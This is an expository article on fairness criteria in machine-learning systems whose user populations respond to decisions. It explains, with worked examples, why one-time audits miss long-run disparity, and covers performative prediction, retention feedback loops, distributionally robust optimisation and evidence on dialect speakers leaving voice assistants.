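# Fairness criteria in systems that change their own population, and why one-time audits miss long-run disparity

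## Fairness criteria, audits and populations that respond to decisions

A fairness criterion is a rule that some statistic of a system's decisions must be equal, or nearly equal, across groups, such as men and women or two ethnic groups. The statistic may be the share of applicants who get a loan, the share of creditworthy applicants who get one, or the rate of mistakes. Lenders, employers and police forces use statistical models in decisions about people. Researchers and regulators check those models against fairness criteria, usually with data from a single period.

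Decisions also have consequences that such a check does not measure. A rejected applicant may not apply again, a borrower who defaults gets a worse credit score, and police officers file reports mostly about the streets they patrol. The next round of decisions involves a different population, or a different record of the same one. If the equalised statistic has little to do with what drives those changes, the disparity between two groups can grow even though the system passes each individual check.

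### Three criteria on one table

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group a and 100 from group b. In group a, 60 would repay a loan; in group b, 40 would. The lender cannot see this in advance and relies on an imperfect score, with these results:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 45 | 30 |
| Would repay, rejected | 15 | 10 |
| Would default, approved | 5 | 20 |
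| Would default, rejected | 35 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 75% | 75% |
| Error rate | 20% | 30% |

Write D = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a person who would repay, and G for the group. Demographic parity (some papers say statistical parity) requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

Pr(D = 1 | G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | G = b)

The lender approves 50 people in each group, which satisfies demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to this criterion. A lender can meet it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, at equal rates. The criterion also fails a lender that approves exactly the people who would repay, whenever repayment rates differ between groups. Here, that lender would approve 60 people in group a and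 40 in group b.

Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at people who would succeed and requires equal true positive rates:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

The lender passes again, with 45 out of 60 and 30 out of 40. Equalised loss, one of the criteria that Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, compared, requires equal average error. When every mistake counts the same, the formula is:

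Pr(D ≠ Y | G = a) = Pr(D ≠ Y | G = b)

The lender fails here because it misjudges 20 people in group a and 30 in group b. Twenty of those 30 are people it approves who will default.

If the lender then finds better information about group b and turns down ten of those 20, the error rate falls to 20% in both groups and the true positive rate stays at 75%, but the approval rate in group b drops to 40% and demographic parity fails. Better data do not always remove such conflicts, so someone has to choose which criterion to meet. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) cites a proof that, outside trivial settings, no system can simultaneously equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and the success rate among the people it selects.

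### What a one-time audit measures

A one-time audit measures a fairness criterion on data from a single period. For the criteria above, it needs the decision, group and outcome for each person. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of those three variables, not on how the model works. With two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, the eight counts in the upper half of the table are enough to compute all three criteria.

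In practice an auditor often has fewer than eight. A real lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so an auditor has to estimate the true positive rate or run an experiment to measure it. Approval rates can be computed from the decision log alone, so demographic parity is the easiest criterion to audit, whatever its merits.

The audit holds three things fixed: who is in the pool, how likely each person is to succeed, and how the records were produced. Data from Barcelona's public employment agency show how much these can matter. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. An accurate audit in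 either year would therefore have been a poor guide to the gap in the other.

The reason the gap narrowed is unknown. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9% over the same years, and halving both groups' rates would by itself halve the gap in percentage points, to roughly 3.3. The rest of the narrowing could come from fairer treatment or from a change in who applied, and the data cannot separate the two. The data also contain no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. This may be an artefact of data cleaning. If older people really were absent, comparing rates among the candidates would not reveal it. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm, and so has an interest in concluding that systems need continuous evaluation, but the yearly figures do not depend on that conclusion.

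Audits can also become outdated because the model itself changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) followed up an audit of language models that screened business ventures for funding. In one model, which its provider still served under the same name, the funding premium had fallen to about four fifths of the size first measured. Population change is harder to guard against because it can happen while the model stays the same.

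### Fixed points, stable and unstable

Population dynamics are the rule by which today's decisions change tomorrow's group sizes, scores, skills or records. Let s be group b's share of a service's users, and suppose that the share in the next round is

s′ = 0.5 + k(s − 0.5)

where k measures how strongly an imbalance in one round carries over into the next. At s = 0.5 the rule returns 0.5 for any k. Such a state, which reproduces itself from round to round, is a fixed point.

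Whether the fixed point is stable depends on k. Suppose group b's share starts at 0.49. With k = 0.5, the share rises to 0.495, then 0.4975, and the imbalance dies out, so the fixed point is stable. With k = 1.5, the fixed point is unstable because a small disturbance grows. The share falls to 0.485, then 0.4775, then 0.466, and reaches 0.116 after nine rounds. In the tenth round the rule gives a negative number, which means that group b has gone. An auditor who arrived in the first round would find a share of 49% in both systems and could not use that figure to distinguish them.

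The number k summarises a feedback loop, a cycle in which decisions change the data used for later decisions. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a tool for simulating long-term fairness, distinguishes balancing loops, which resist change, from reinforcing loops, which push a system further in the direction it is already going. A loop is therefore not a fault in itself, but a system can be stable in an undesirable state, such as a fixed point at which one group holds a tenth of the places.

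Both kinds of behaviour can follow from the same fair selection rule. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two initially identical groups, made up of "high" and "low" types, and a college with room for less than half the population. The college admits high types first and at equal rates in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity in every round. Attendance raises the chance of being a high type in the next generation. Gaps between the groups open by chance and on average close again, though slowly if college has a large effect. But if members of whichever group is ahead also get a slightly higher chance of becoming high types, the gaps persist and one group keeps a permanent lead. The model is deliberately simple, though simulations of a richer one support it. It shows that inequality can last even when selection is fair in every round,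 but it doesn't establish how often this happens in real institutions.

### Performative prediction

Performative prediction is a general machine learning framework for models that alter their own data. Ordinary training assumes a fixed source of data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a distribution map, where D(θ) is the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Retraining then becomes an update rule, because each new model fits data that the previous one helped to produce. In one of the paper's examples, a pattern has true strength μ, use of the model adds ε times the model's own estimate, and retraining gives θ′ = μ + εθ. With μ and ε both at 0.2, an estimate of 0.2 becomes 0.24, then 0.248, and settles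 at the fixed point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) likens such a point to an echo chamber. The data collected there are always consistent with the model, even if a different model would do better on the data it would itself produce (in this example, one with θ = 0.33). The basic map has no memory, so the same model always yields the same data. That fits some fairness problems badly, since people who have left a service do not all return when the old model is restored.

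### What a decision can change

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops into five types by the part of the system that a decision feeds back into. Three channels are enough for most purposes.

The first is participation. Speech recognition products have worked less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers give up on a product, its maker collects recordings mainly from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. The maker will find this hard to notice because the people with the most errors no longer appear in its data. Researchers have measured the accent gap, but it is a plausible hypothesis, not an established finding, that speakers leave because of it.

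Decisions can also change qualification, the probability that a person would succeed if selected. Chouldechova and Roth give the example of a college that lowers its admissions bar for one group. This may raise the group's qualifications later, because more of its children grow up with college-educated parents and because students have more reason to work for a place they could get. Pagan and colleagues distinguish a person's real traits from the observable features used as proxies for them. A credit score, for example, rises after repayment and falls after default, and it can change while the borrower's underlying ability to pay stays the same.

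The third channel is the data the system collects. A hiring model gets data on skills only from people the firm hired, and a crime model gets data on offences only from places where officers were present to record them. This feedback loop can make the data more and more lopsided even if the population stays the same.

All three channels can operate in one system, and a criterion that suits one may be irrelevant to another. For participation, Zhang and colleagues stated that the gap in representation (each group's share of the people in the system) widens over time if the factors that a criterion equalises do not match what makes users stay. The same test extends to the other two channels, so for any system one can ask whether the criterion equalises the factors that drive change in the population or its records.

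The lender's original table leads to three different outcomes, depending on what changes the population. If rejected applicants leave and approved ones stay, 50 people remain in each group, so demographic parity equalises retention as well as approval rates. If people leave when the lender misjudges them, 80 remain in group a and 70 in group b. Group b's share of the pool then falls from 50% to about 47% in one round, even though the lender passed on both approval rates and true positive rates. A fuller retention equation would also add newcomers. If everyone stays and defaults lower credit scores, scores fall for 5 people in group a and 20 in group b, so a fairness rule can harm the borrowers it should help.

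### The research since 2018

In March 2018, about fifty experts met in Philadelphia to review research on fairness in machine learning. In their report on the meeting, Chouldechova and Roth wrote that the "vast majority" of the computer science work dealt with one-shot classification. Economists writing about affirmative action had long considered how a policy changes people's later qualifications. A handful of computer scientists had begun to model such effects, but the report called most of the resulting predictions "brittle to the specific modeling assumptions made". Papers on lending, predictive policing and users who abandon a service appeared the same year, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) classifies them as special cases of performative prediction.

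The main result has held up since then as a statement about what can happen. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) lists as a central finding of the field that imposing fairness in each round may not achieve it over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group. However, in the model in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026), simple investment policies can make long-run disparities vanish with little loss to the decision-maker.

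There is much less evidence from deployed systems. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a survey of methods that monitor or enforce fairness while a system runs, criticizes most earlier work for securing fairness at design time, even though fairness is often not static. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field's definitions and methods, and its list of open problems includes realistic dynamics, shared benchmarks and people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. In its comparison of methods for learning fair decisions over time, eleven of the thirteen entries list no application.

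## Minority users leaving a text predictor trained on average error

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) built a mathematical model of the participation channel, in which badly served users leave and stop contributing data, and tested part of it on a text predictor. They considered a service that does not record its users' groups, such as native and non-native speakers, and whose developers train each new version to minimize average error.

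### The retention equation

In each round the model serves every group with some average loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. Some users leave, newcomers arrive, and the developers retrain on data from whoever is present. For each group,

users in the next round = current users × retention rate + new arrivals

or N′ = N × ν(L) + b, where L is the group's average loss and ν is a function that converts loss into a retention rate. The only requirement on ν is that higher loss means lower retention. A simple choice is ν(L) = 1 − L, where L is the error rate, so that a group with 20% errors loses 20% of its users each round.

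Suppose 100 people join a group in every round. If 90% of members stay each round, a group of 1,000 remains at 1,000. If 80% stay, it falls to 900, then 820, and eventually levels off at 500. If the share of users who leave equals the error rate, a rise in that rate from 10% to 20% therefore halves the group in the long run.

Training on average error favours the larger group because the average weights each group's loss by its share of the users. If group a makes up 90% of users, a change to the model that lowers group a's loss by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.09. The same change could raise group b's loss by 0.5 and add only 0.05 to the average, so developers who aim to minimise average error will adopt it. Some of group b's users then leave, its share drops below 10%, and its loss counts even less in training the next version.

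### When the fair point is unstable

The process doesn't need a large majority to start. In the simplest example that Hashimoto and colleagues give, a model outputs a single number θ for everyone. Group a's users want 1 and group b's want −1, the loss is the squared distance between θ and what the user wants, and the retention rate is exp(−loss). The θ with the lowest average loss is the mean of what current users want, which depends on the group shares:

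| Group a's share | θ | Loss, group a | Loss, group b | Retention, group a | Retention, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 53% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 96% | 4% |

With equal shares, the model passes an audit of equalised loss. Only loss drives users away in this example, so the audit measures the right quantity, but it doesn't show whether the balance will last.

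If group a becomes slightly larger, two effects compete. Retraining moves θ towards 1, which lowers group a's loss and raises group b's, while equal numbers of newcomers join both groups and dilute the imbalance. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a fixed point with equal group sizes and equal losses is unstable if the first effect is strong enough relative to the second. Specifically, it is unstable if a measure of how far a small shift in the shares pushes the groups' losses apart after retraining exceeds the number of groups times the fraction of users who leave each round, divided by the sensitivity of retention to loss.

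The first number comes from the slopes of the two loss curves at θ = 0, which are −2 for group a and 2 for group b, and the curvature of the average loss, which is 2. Multiplying the slopes pairwise and dividing by the curvature gives a two-by-two matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is 4. The second number comes from retention. When the loss is 1, about 63% of users (1 − 1/e) leave each round, and retention falls at a rate of 1/e, about 0.37, per unit of loss. With two groups, the second number is 2 × 0.63/0.37, or about 3.4. Since 4 is greater than 3.4, the fair point is unstable.

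The margin is narrow, so the imbalance grows slowly at first. The retention equation gives a growth factor of 3/e, about 1.10, per round, so a small imbalance doubles roughly every seven rounds. The only other equilibria are models that serve one group perfectly. Group b doesn't disappear, because newcomers keep arriving, but at θ = 1 fewer than 2% of them stay for another round. Group a keeps nearly all its users and continues to grow.

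The fair point can become stable if users leave more readily. If retention were exp(−2 × loss), the second number would rise to about 6.4 and the imbalance would disappear over time. Only 14% of users would stay from one round to the next, so newcomers, arriving in equal numbers from each group, would largely restore the balance. This depends on equal recruitment, which a product with a bad reputation in one community may not achieve.

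If the loss is the plain distance between θ and what the user wants, the best θ is the median, which jumps to the larger group's position as soon as that group has more than half of the users. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no retention function can then stabilise the fair point.

They also simulated a classification task with two groups of equal size. Each group was a cluster of points in a plane, and the model separated positive from negative cases with a straight line. One line worked well for both clusters, but the best line for either cluster alone did no better than chance on the other. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 newcomers per round, and its retention rate equalled the model's accuracy on that group. Accuracy was high and similar for both groups at first. Random fluctuations then left one group with slightly fewer users, and retraining tilted the line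 towards the other. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group, and the model classified its cases poorly.

In most of the ten runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly only after about round 300. A real service would reach that round in less than a year if it retrained daily, but in about 25 years if it retrained monthly.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

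If developers knew who belonged to which group, they could minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted a method that works without group labels, since many services don't collect them. They used distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model against the worst plausible reweighting of its data:

1. The developers choose the smallest group share they want to protect, say 20%.
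2. They allow every reweighting of the training data within a certain distance of the original. The distance is large enough that putting all the weight on any group with at least a 20% share is one of the options.
3. They train the model to minimise its loss under the worst allowed reweighting. Every protected group's loss is at or below that figure, so reducing it lowers a ceiling on all their losses at once.
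4. In practice, the calculation reduces to a threshold. Examples with a loss below the threshold contribute nothing, and the others contribute the square of the excess. With a threshold of 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1.
5. The developers search for the threshold that gives the lowest ceiling, and they repeat the whole procedure in each round.

In the median example with a 90:10 split, average-loss training puts θ almost exactly at the majority's position, whereas DRO puts it near 0, about equally far from both groups. In the simulated classification task, DRO kept accuracy at about 80% over the rounds where ordinary training broke down. Accuracy was about 75% even for a group that supplied only 1% of the data.

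Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that if a group starts above the protected share and makes up more than that share of newcomers, it will remain above the protected share in every later round as long as its loss stays low enough each round. The loss threshold depends on the retention function, which a real company would have to estimate, and the researchers concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

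### The autocomplete experiment

To test the idea on people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. An earlier study had estimated each tweet's dialect. Each training set contained 366,361 tweets, of which 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% were in African-American English. The researchers trained two models on each mixture, one to minimize average loss and one with DRO. All ten were bigram models, which predict the next word from the previous word alone and are far weaker than current language models.

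Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then retyped ten tweets each. They clicked letters on an on-screen keyboard while one of the models suggested words. For each model, 50 workers got tweets in African-American English and 50 got tweets in Standard American English, for a total of 1,000 responses. Afterwards the workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The researchers treated the share of "yes" answers as the retention rate.

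They had answers for only five mixtures of dialects, so they interpolated between them and fed the results into the retention equation to simulate how the two user groups would change over time. With DRO, median satisfaction among the minority users rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for users of Standard American English. The gain in retention compounds over time. With constant arrivals, a group that keeps 70% of its users each round levels off at 3.3 times its arrivals per round, and one that keeps 85% levels off at 6.7 times.

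This is good evidence that the training method changed how useful the suggestions were for each kind of text, but much weaker evidence about people leaving. The researchers assigned each worker a dialect, so someone who retyped African-American English may not have spoken it, and may have minded errors less than a person whose own words the system kept getting wrong. After a task that should have taken about ten minutes, the workers said whether they intended to stay. Nobody observed whether they came back or retrained a model on the data of those who stayed. Hashimoto and colleagues considered a full online experiment too expensive.

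Another weakness of the satisfaction score is that it came from a question about how happy workers were with the paid task. The researchers asked separately about the suggestions themselves, but they used that question only to screen out careless answers.

Minority users were unexpectedly satisfied with the DRO models, a result that ran against the theory. Written comments suggested this was because people valued a correct suggestion of slang more than one of a common word, whereas training loss counts each as one word predicted. If such preferences also affect who stays, users of one dialect could leave faster than users of the other even when the model has equal loss for both.

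### Where the remedy can fail

DRO prioritizes examples with high loss, which need not come from a disadvantaged group. A group that is well served on average may contain a small set of very hard cases, and DRO can prioritize those instead. For this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, where the groups that need protection are known and may differ from the ones DRO implicitly picks out. Mislabelled data cause a related problem, because DRO gives extra weight to the outliers that standard robust statistics discards. An adversary who submits strange data could therefore pass for a minority group.

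Such remedies may not be stable when the population keeps responding to the model. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied repeated retraining in a version of performative prediction where the next population depends on both the model and the current population. It found that adding a standard fairness method in each round can prevent retraining from converging.

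One of their examples adds a penalty for differences between the groups' losses. If the penalty is strong enough, the training objective is no longer convex, or bowl-shaped. The convergence proofs rely on that shape, so they no longer apply, although the system could still converge. The example also keeps the group shares and the data fixed, so the algebra alone doesn't show a population changing for the worse, but Jin and colleagues also report an empirical illustration.

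The example for DRO again has groups at 1 and −1. Group a starts with 40% of the users, and its share in each later round is 0.5 × (1 + θ), where θ is the model's parameter. The reweighting first puts 60% of the weight on group a, which gives θ = 0.2 and raises group a's share to 60%. It then puts 60% of the weight on group b, which gives θ = −0.2 and returns group a's share to 40%. The model alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever.

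This oscillation depends on a shortcut in which Jin and colleagues choose the weights that are worst for the current model, then fit the next model to those fixed weights. Full DRO requires the next model to do well against all the allowed weights at once. In this example, it chooses θ = 0 in the first round, because both groups then have a loss of 1, so the average is 1 under any weights. Any other θ has an average loss above 1 under equal weights, which are allowed. The shares then become equal and stay equal. The example therefore shows that reweighting one step at a time can cause oscillation, but it doesn't show that exact DRO oscillates. Jin and colleagues' claim that the 2018 method has no general guarantee of convergence is better supported, because the earlier proof shows that a group's share stays above a floor, and a model could still fluctuate above that floor.

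Jin and colleagues propose three gentler alternatives. One adds a penalty on each group's squared loss, another penalises each example's squared loss and so needs no group labels, and the third reweights the groups according to their losses in the previous round. They proved that retraining with any of these converges to a single stable point if the population responds weakly enough to the model. The stronger the penalty, the weaker the response has to be for this guarantee to hold. In tests on synthetic data, credit records and images of handwritten digits, the methods reduced disparities between groups. However, the researchers wrote the rules for how the populations responded, and some runs with a small neural network were unstable.

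### Evidence from real users

This feedback loop operates in a real product only if speakers of minority dialects get worse results and leave more often because of them. The worse results are well documented. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, cite a test of speech recognisers from five large technology companies that found error rates for African American speakers up to twice those for white speakers. Newer systems still have the problem. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that dialect variation lowered the performance of AI email agents on all three benchmarks tested, although the test texts were a deliberate worst case, with dialect features used as densely as possible.

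Whether people leave is harder to establish. The best measurements come from an Apple study, *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which analysed logs from English-speaking smartphone users in the United States. Reviewers judged whether an assistant had replied helpfully in one interaction from each of about 14,000 users. The researchers then compared users with similar devices, requests and past activity. An unhelpful reply made users less likely to return. The difference peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about a day and was no longer statistically significant after about a week. This effect is small, but it comes from a single reply, and people whom an assistant misunderstands every day might react more strongly.

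Xiu and colleagues also followed 5,000 users over six months and measured how unusual their wording was, using a metric called perplexity. New users who dropped out averaged a perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. The assistant was also nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful reply to high-perplexity requests. This fits the retention equation, but a request can be unusual because of its dialect, a rare topic or a complicated sentence, and the researchers did not break the results down by dialect.

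They also calculated how departures distort surveys of active users. If 60% of all users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, a survey of those who return will show 68% satisfaction. With the 3.2-point effect they measured for a single bad reply, the error is less than one point. A survey of current users is therefore seriously misleading only if bad experiences drive away many more people than one bad reply does.

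Studies of dialect speakers rely on self-reports. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-served dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. When asked how they dealt with recognition problems, 49.8% ticked "I just stop using it". The figure ranged from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson, where the sample had only 25 people.

Liang and Wassink's description of this as abandonment is probably too strong. Respondents could tick several answers, and 83% said they repeated themselves. All of them reported using voice technology regularly, so many may have meant that they give up on a request or a particular device. But a sample of regular users excludes anyone who has left for good. The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, so it can't show that dialect speakers quit more often.

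Interview studies describe both users who left and users who stayed. *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant with an African accent who abandoned a voice assistant after repeated failures. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed 13 Black American users of writing tools such as autocorrect and ChatGPT. Several were frustrated when the software changed their slang, and one avoided AI tools for topics related to race. Many still valued the tools for making their writing sound more professional.

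Users may change their speech more often than they leave. In the two-week diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, 28 of 30 African American participants said they modified their speech so that voice technology would understand them. The researchers had recruited people who already blamed errors on their way of speaking, so the share is likely to be lower among African American users in general. Still, adaptation can distort the data even if nobody leaves, because a company that records only the modified speech gets few examples of the dialect. The retention equation would miss this because it tracks the number of users. The company could ask for the missing data, since 75.5% of respondents in the survey by Liang and Wassink were willing to contribute voice samples.

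Language differences may also keep people from starting. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Microsoft AI for Good Research Lab, 2025) compared AI use in 147 countries and economies. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, it found that the share of people who use AI was about 20% lower in places where the main languages have little training data than elsewhere. In the retention equation, such a gap would reduce new arrivals, not the retention rate. Differences between countries can have many other causes, and *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) notes a lack of large-scale evidence on which languages people use with AI systems.

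Hashimoto and colleagues' model gives every group the same retention function, but groups may react differently to the same errors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* describes an experiment in which Black participants who experienced high error rates viewed the technology less favourably than those who experienced low ones, while white participants showed no such difference. If attitudes like these affect who stays, equal error rates would still produce unequal retention.

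## Fairness rules that equalise something other than what makes users leave

The developers in Hashimoto and colleagues' model minimised average error and applied no fairness criterion. Zhang and colleagues analysed a remedy that still minimises average error but requires some statistic, such as the approval rate, to be equal across groups. They found that this remedy can easily fail if the statistic has little to do with why users leave.

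### Equal approval rates, unequal departures

Zhang and colleagues used the same retention equation as Hashimoto and colleagues, but let the retention rate depend on whatever matters to people in a given application. This might be accuracy in speaker verification or medical diagnosis, and approval in lending or hiring.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group join a service every round. The service approves half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity, but it misjudges 10% of group a and 30% of group b. The retention rate is one minus the error rate. If each group starts with 1,000 users, the next round has 1,000 × 0.9 + 1,000 = 1,900 users from group a and 1,000 × 0.7 + 1,000 = 1,700 from group b. Later rounds continue in the same direction:

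| Round | Group a | Group b | Group b's share | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 47% | 19% |
| 5 | 4,686 | 2,941 | 39% | 18% |
| 10 | 6,862 | 3,267 | 32% | 16% |
| 20 | 8,906 | 3,331 | 27% | 15% |
| Limit | 10,000 | 3,333 | 25% | 15% |

A group stops growing when departures equal arrivals. If β is the number of arrivals per round and π the retention rate, this happens at β/(1 − π) users, so the ratio of group a to group b approaches

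(β_a/β_b) · (1 − π_b)/(1 − π_a)

In the example, the ratio is 1 × 0.3/0.1 = 3. If both groups had an error rate of 0.20, each would level off at 5,000 users.

Someone who watched only the aggregate figures could easily miss the problem, because group b's headcount rises in every round and average error falls from 20% to 15%. The average falls even though nobody gets better service, because the users with the most errors make up a shrinking share of all users.

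The table holds each group's error rate fixed. In the full model the error rates change too, because the decision-maker recalculates its rule for each new mix of users, and this makes the disparity worse.

### How a shift in shares reinforces itself

The decision-maker in the model sees one score per person and accepts everyone above a threshold, which can differ between the groups. In each round it picks the pair of thresholds that satisfies a fairness criterion with the lowest average error among current users. Zhang and colleagues compared four criteria: the same threshold for both groups, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised loss. Their version of equal opportunity equalises false positive rates, so that unqualified people are accepted equally often in each group. The usual version equalises true positive rates, but they note that the analysis is essentially the same for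 both.

The feedback loop has five steps:

1. Group a's share of the users rises slightly.
2. Group a's errors now count for more in the average, so the best permitted thresholds move towards the ones that suit group a.
3. Group a's error rate falls and group b's rises.
4. Group a's retention rate rises and group b's falls.
5. Group a's share rises further, and the loop repeats.

Zhang and colleagues' monotonicity condition holds if a larger share for one group always leads to higher retention for that group and lower retention for the other. Their Theorem 1 assumes this condition and covers two groups that start in proportion to their arrivals and are both still growing. If one group has even slightly higher retention in the first round, its share rises in every later round and the gap between the two retention rates keeps growing. If retention is equal in the first round, the shares never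 change.

Theorem 2 shows that the condition holds in a common case, when people leave because of the same quantity that the decision-maker minimises. To prove this by contradiction, suppose group a's share rises, and the new best thresholds raise group a's error and lower group b's. That trade was worth making even though group a's errors now count for more. It would have been worth even more in the previous round, when they counted for less, so the previous thresholds cannot have been the best. The proof requires that the score distributions stay the same and that every change in the shares changes the groups' errors.

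The loop operates under three of the four criteria, namely a common threshold, demographic parity and equal false positive rates (Theorem 4). The theorem assumes that, in the range where the scores of qualified and unqualified people overlap, higher scores are more common than lower ones among the qualified and less common among the unqualified. The thresholds then move steadily towards a limit, and the group shares settle at the ratio given above, where π_a and π_b are now the retention rates at that limit.

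The earlier example can be extended to include this effect. Suppose the approval rate A that produces the fewest errors is 60% for group a and 40% for group b, and that near those rates

error in group a = 0.08 + 2(A − 0.6)²

error in group b = 0.28 + 2(A − 0.4)²

Demographic parity requires the same A for both groups. The value with the lowest average error is the average of 60% and 40%, weighted by the groups' shares. With equal shares it is 50%, which gives the original error rates of 10% for group a and 30% for group b. After one round, group b's share is 47%, the best A is 50.6%, and the error rates are 9.8% and 30.2%. A eventually settles at about 56%, with error rates of 8.3% and 33.1% and about 12,000 users from group a and 3,000 from group b. Group b's share is then 20%, compared with 25% when errors stay fixed, even though approval rates are equal in every round.

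Equalised loss avoids the feedback loop because when both groups have the same error rate, the average equals that rate whatever the group shares are, so a group gains no extra influence over the thresholds as it grows. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, equal losses could be unstable because the developers minimised only the average loss and did nothing to restore equality after a disturbance. Zhang and colleagues' decision-maker instead enforces equality in every round, so retention is also equal, and with steady arrivals each group's share of users approaches its share of newcomers.

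Theorem 4 also covers people who leave because they think a system rewards the wrong members of their own group. Zhang and colleagues measure this by the share of a group who are qualified and approved, minus the share who are unqualified and approved. This equals the share who are qualified minus the error rate, so as a driver of departures it is almost the same as accuracy, but it calls for a different criterion. If 60% of group a and 40% of group b are qualified and both have a 20% error rate, the measure is 40% for group a and 20% for group b, so equalising loss would not equalise departures.

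A group's scores can also change in response to the decisions. In one version of the model, the members whom the decisions favour, either the qualified or the unqualified, stay in greater numbers. In another, people who are treated worse over time work to improve their scores. By Theorem 5, the disparity in representation can grow faster in both versions than it would with fixed scores, if the scores change slowly relative to the groups' shares. Extra effort doesn't stop the loop because the best thresholds follow the scores and so move further in the direction that suits the growing group.

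### Can a group disappear?

Zhang and colleagues write that disadvantaged groups may eventually vanish from the system. If the number of arrivals is constant, however, their limiting ratio implies that this can happen only if the other group's retention approaches 100%, because otherwise newcomers keep the disadvantaged group's share above zero.

Recruitment through existing users removes this protection. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender system with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. A newcomer replaces each user who leaves, and the probability that the newcomer belongs to a given group equals that group's current share of users. The second group starts with slightly more than half of the users and ends with 8.9%. If the service in the table above replaced departing users this way, group b's share would fall to 11% after ten rounds and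 continue towards zero, even with fixed error rates.

Jin and colleagues give a simpler example, with no separate stream of newcomers. In each round, the better-served group's share of users grows by one tenth of the difference between the two groups' losses. A group that starts with 70% of the users eventually has all of them. Whether a badly served group shrinks to a minority or disappears therefore depends heavily on how a service finds new users, which an audit of its decisions would not measure.

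### Simulated scores and census records

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on invented score distributions. In group a, 60% of people were qualified, compared with 40% in group b, but the scores separated qualified from unqualified people more cleanly in group b. The retention rate was again one minus the error rate. With equalised loss, each group's share of users matched its share of arrivals. With the other three criteria, the service ended up with mostly group b users, often even when group a had more arrivals.

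A large group can therefore lose out if it is harder to classify. In some runs, group a supplied three quarters of the newcomers and still ended up heavily marginalised. Jin and colleagues later proved that a stronger penalty on the groups' squared losses never increases the final gap in losses. Their proof assumes that the majority always has the lower error, which they describe as natural, but the runs above include cases where it does not.

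Under demographic parity, a small change in arrivals could lead to a very different final mix. Theorem 1 suggests that this could happen because arrivals determine the initial shares, which help determine which group has the higher retention rate in the first round. When the two rates are nearly equal, a few extra newcomers can determine which group grows from then on.

In these runs the decision-maker knew the true score distributions. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a decision-maker that had to learn the distributions from the users who remained, in a version of the model where errors reduced arrivals as well as retention. The disparity became more severe because the shrinking group supplied fewer examples and the rule for that group became less accurate.

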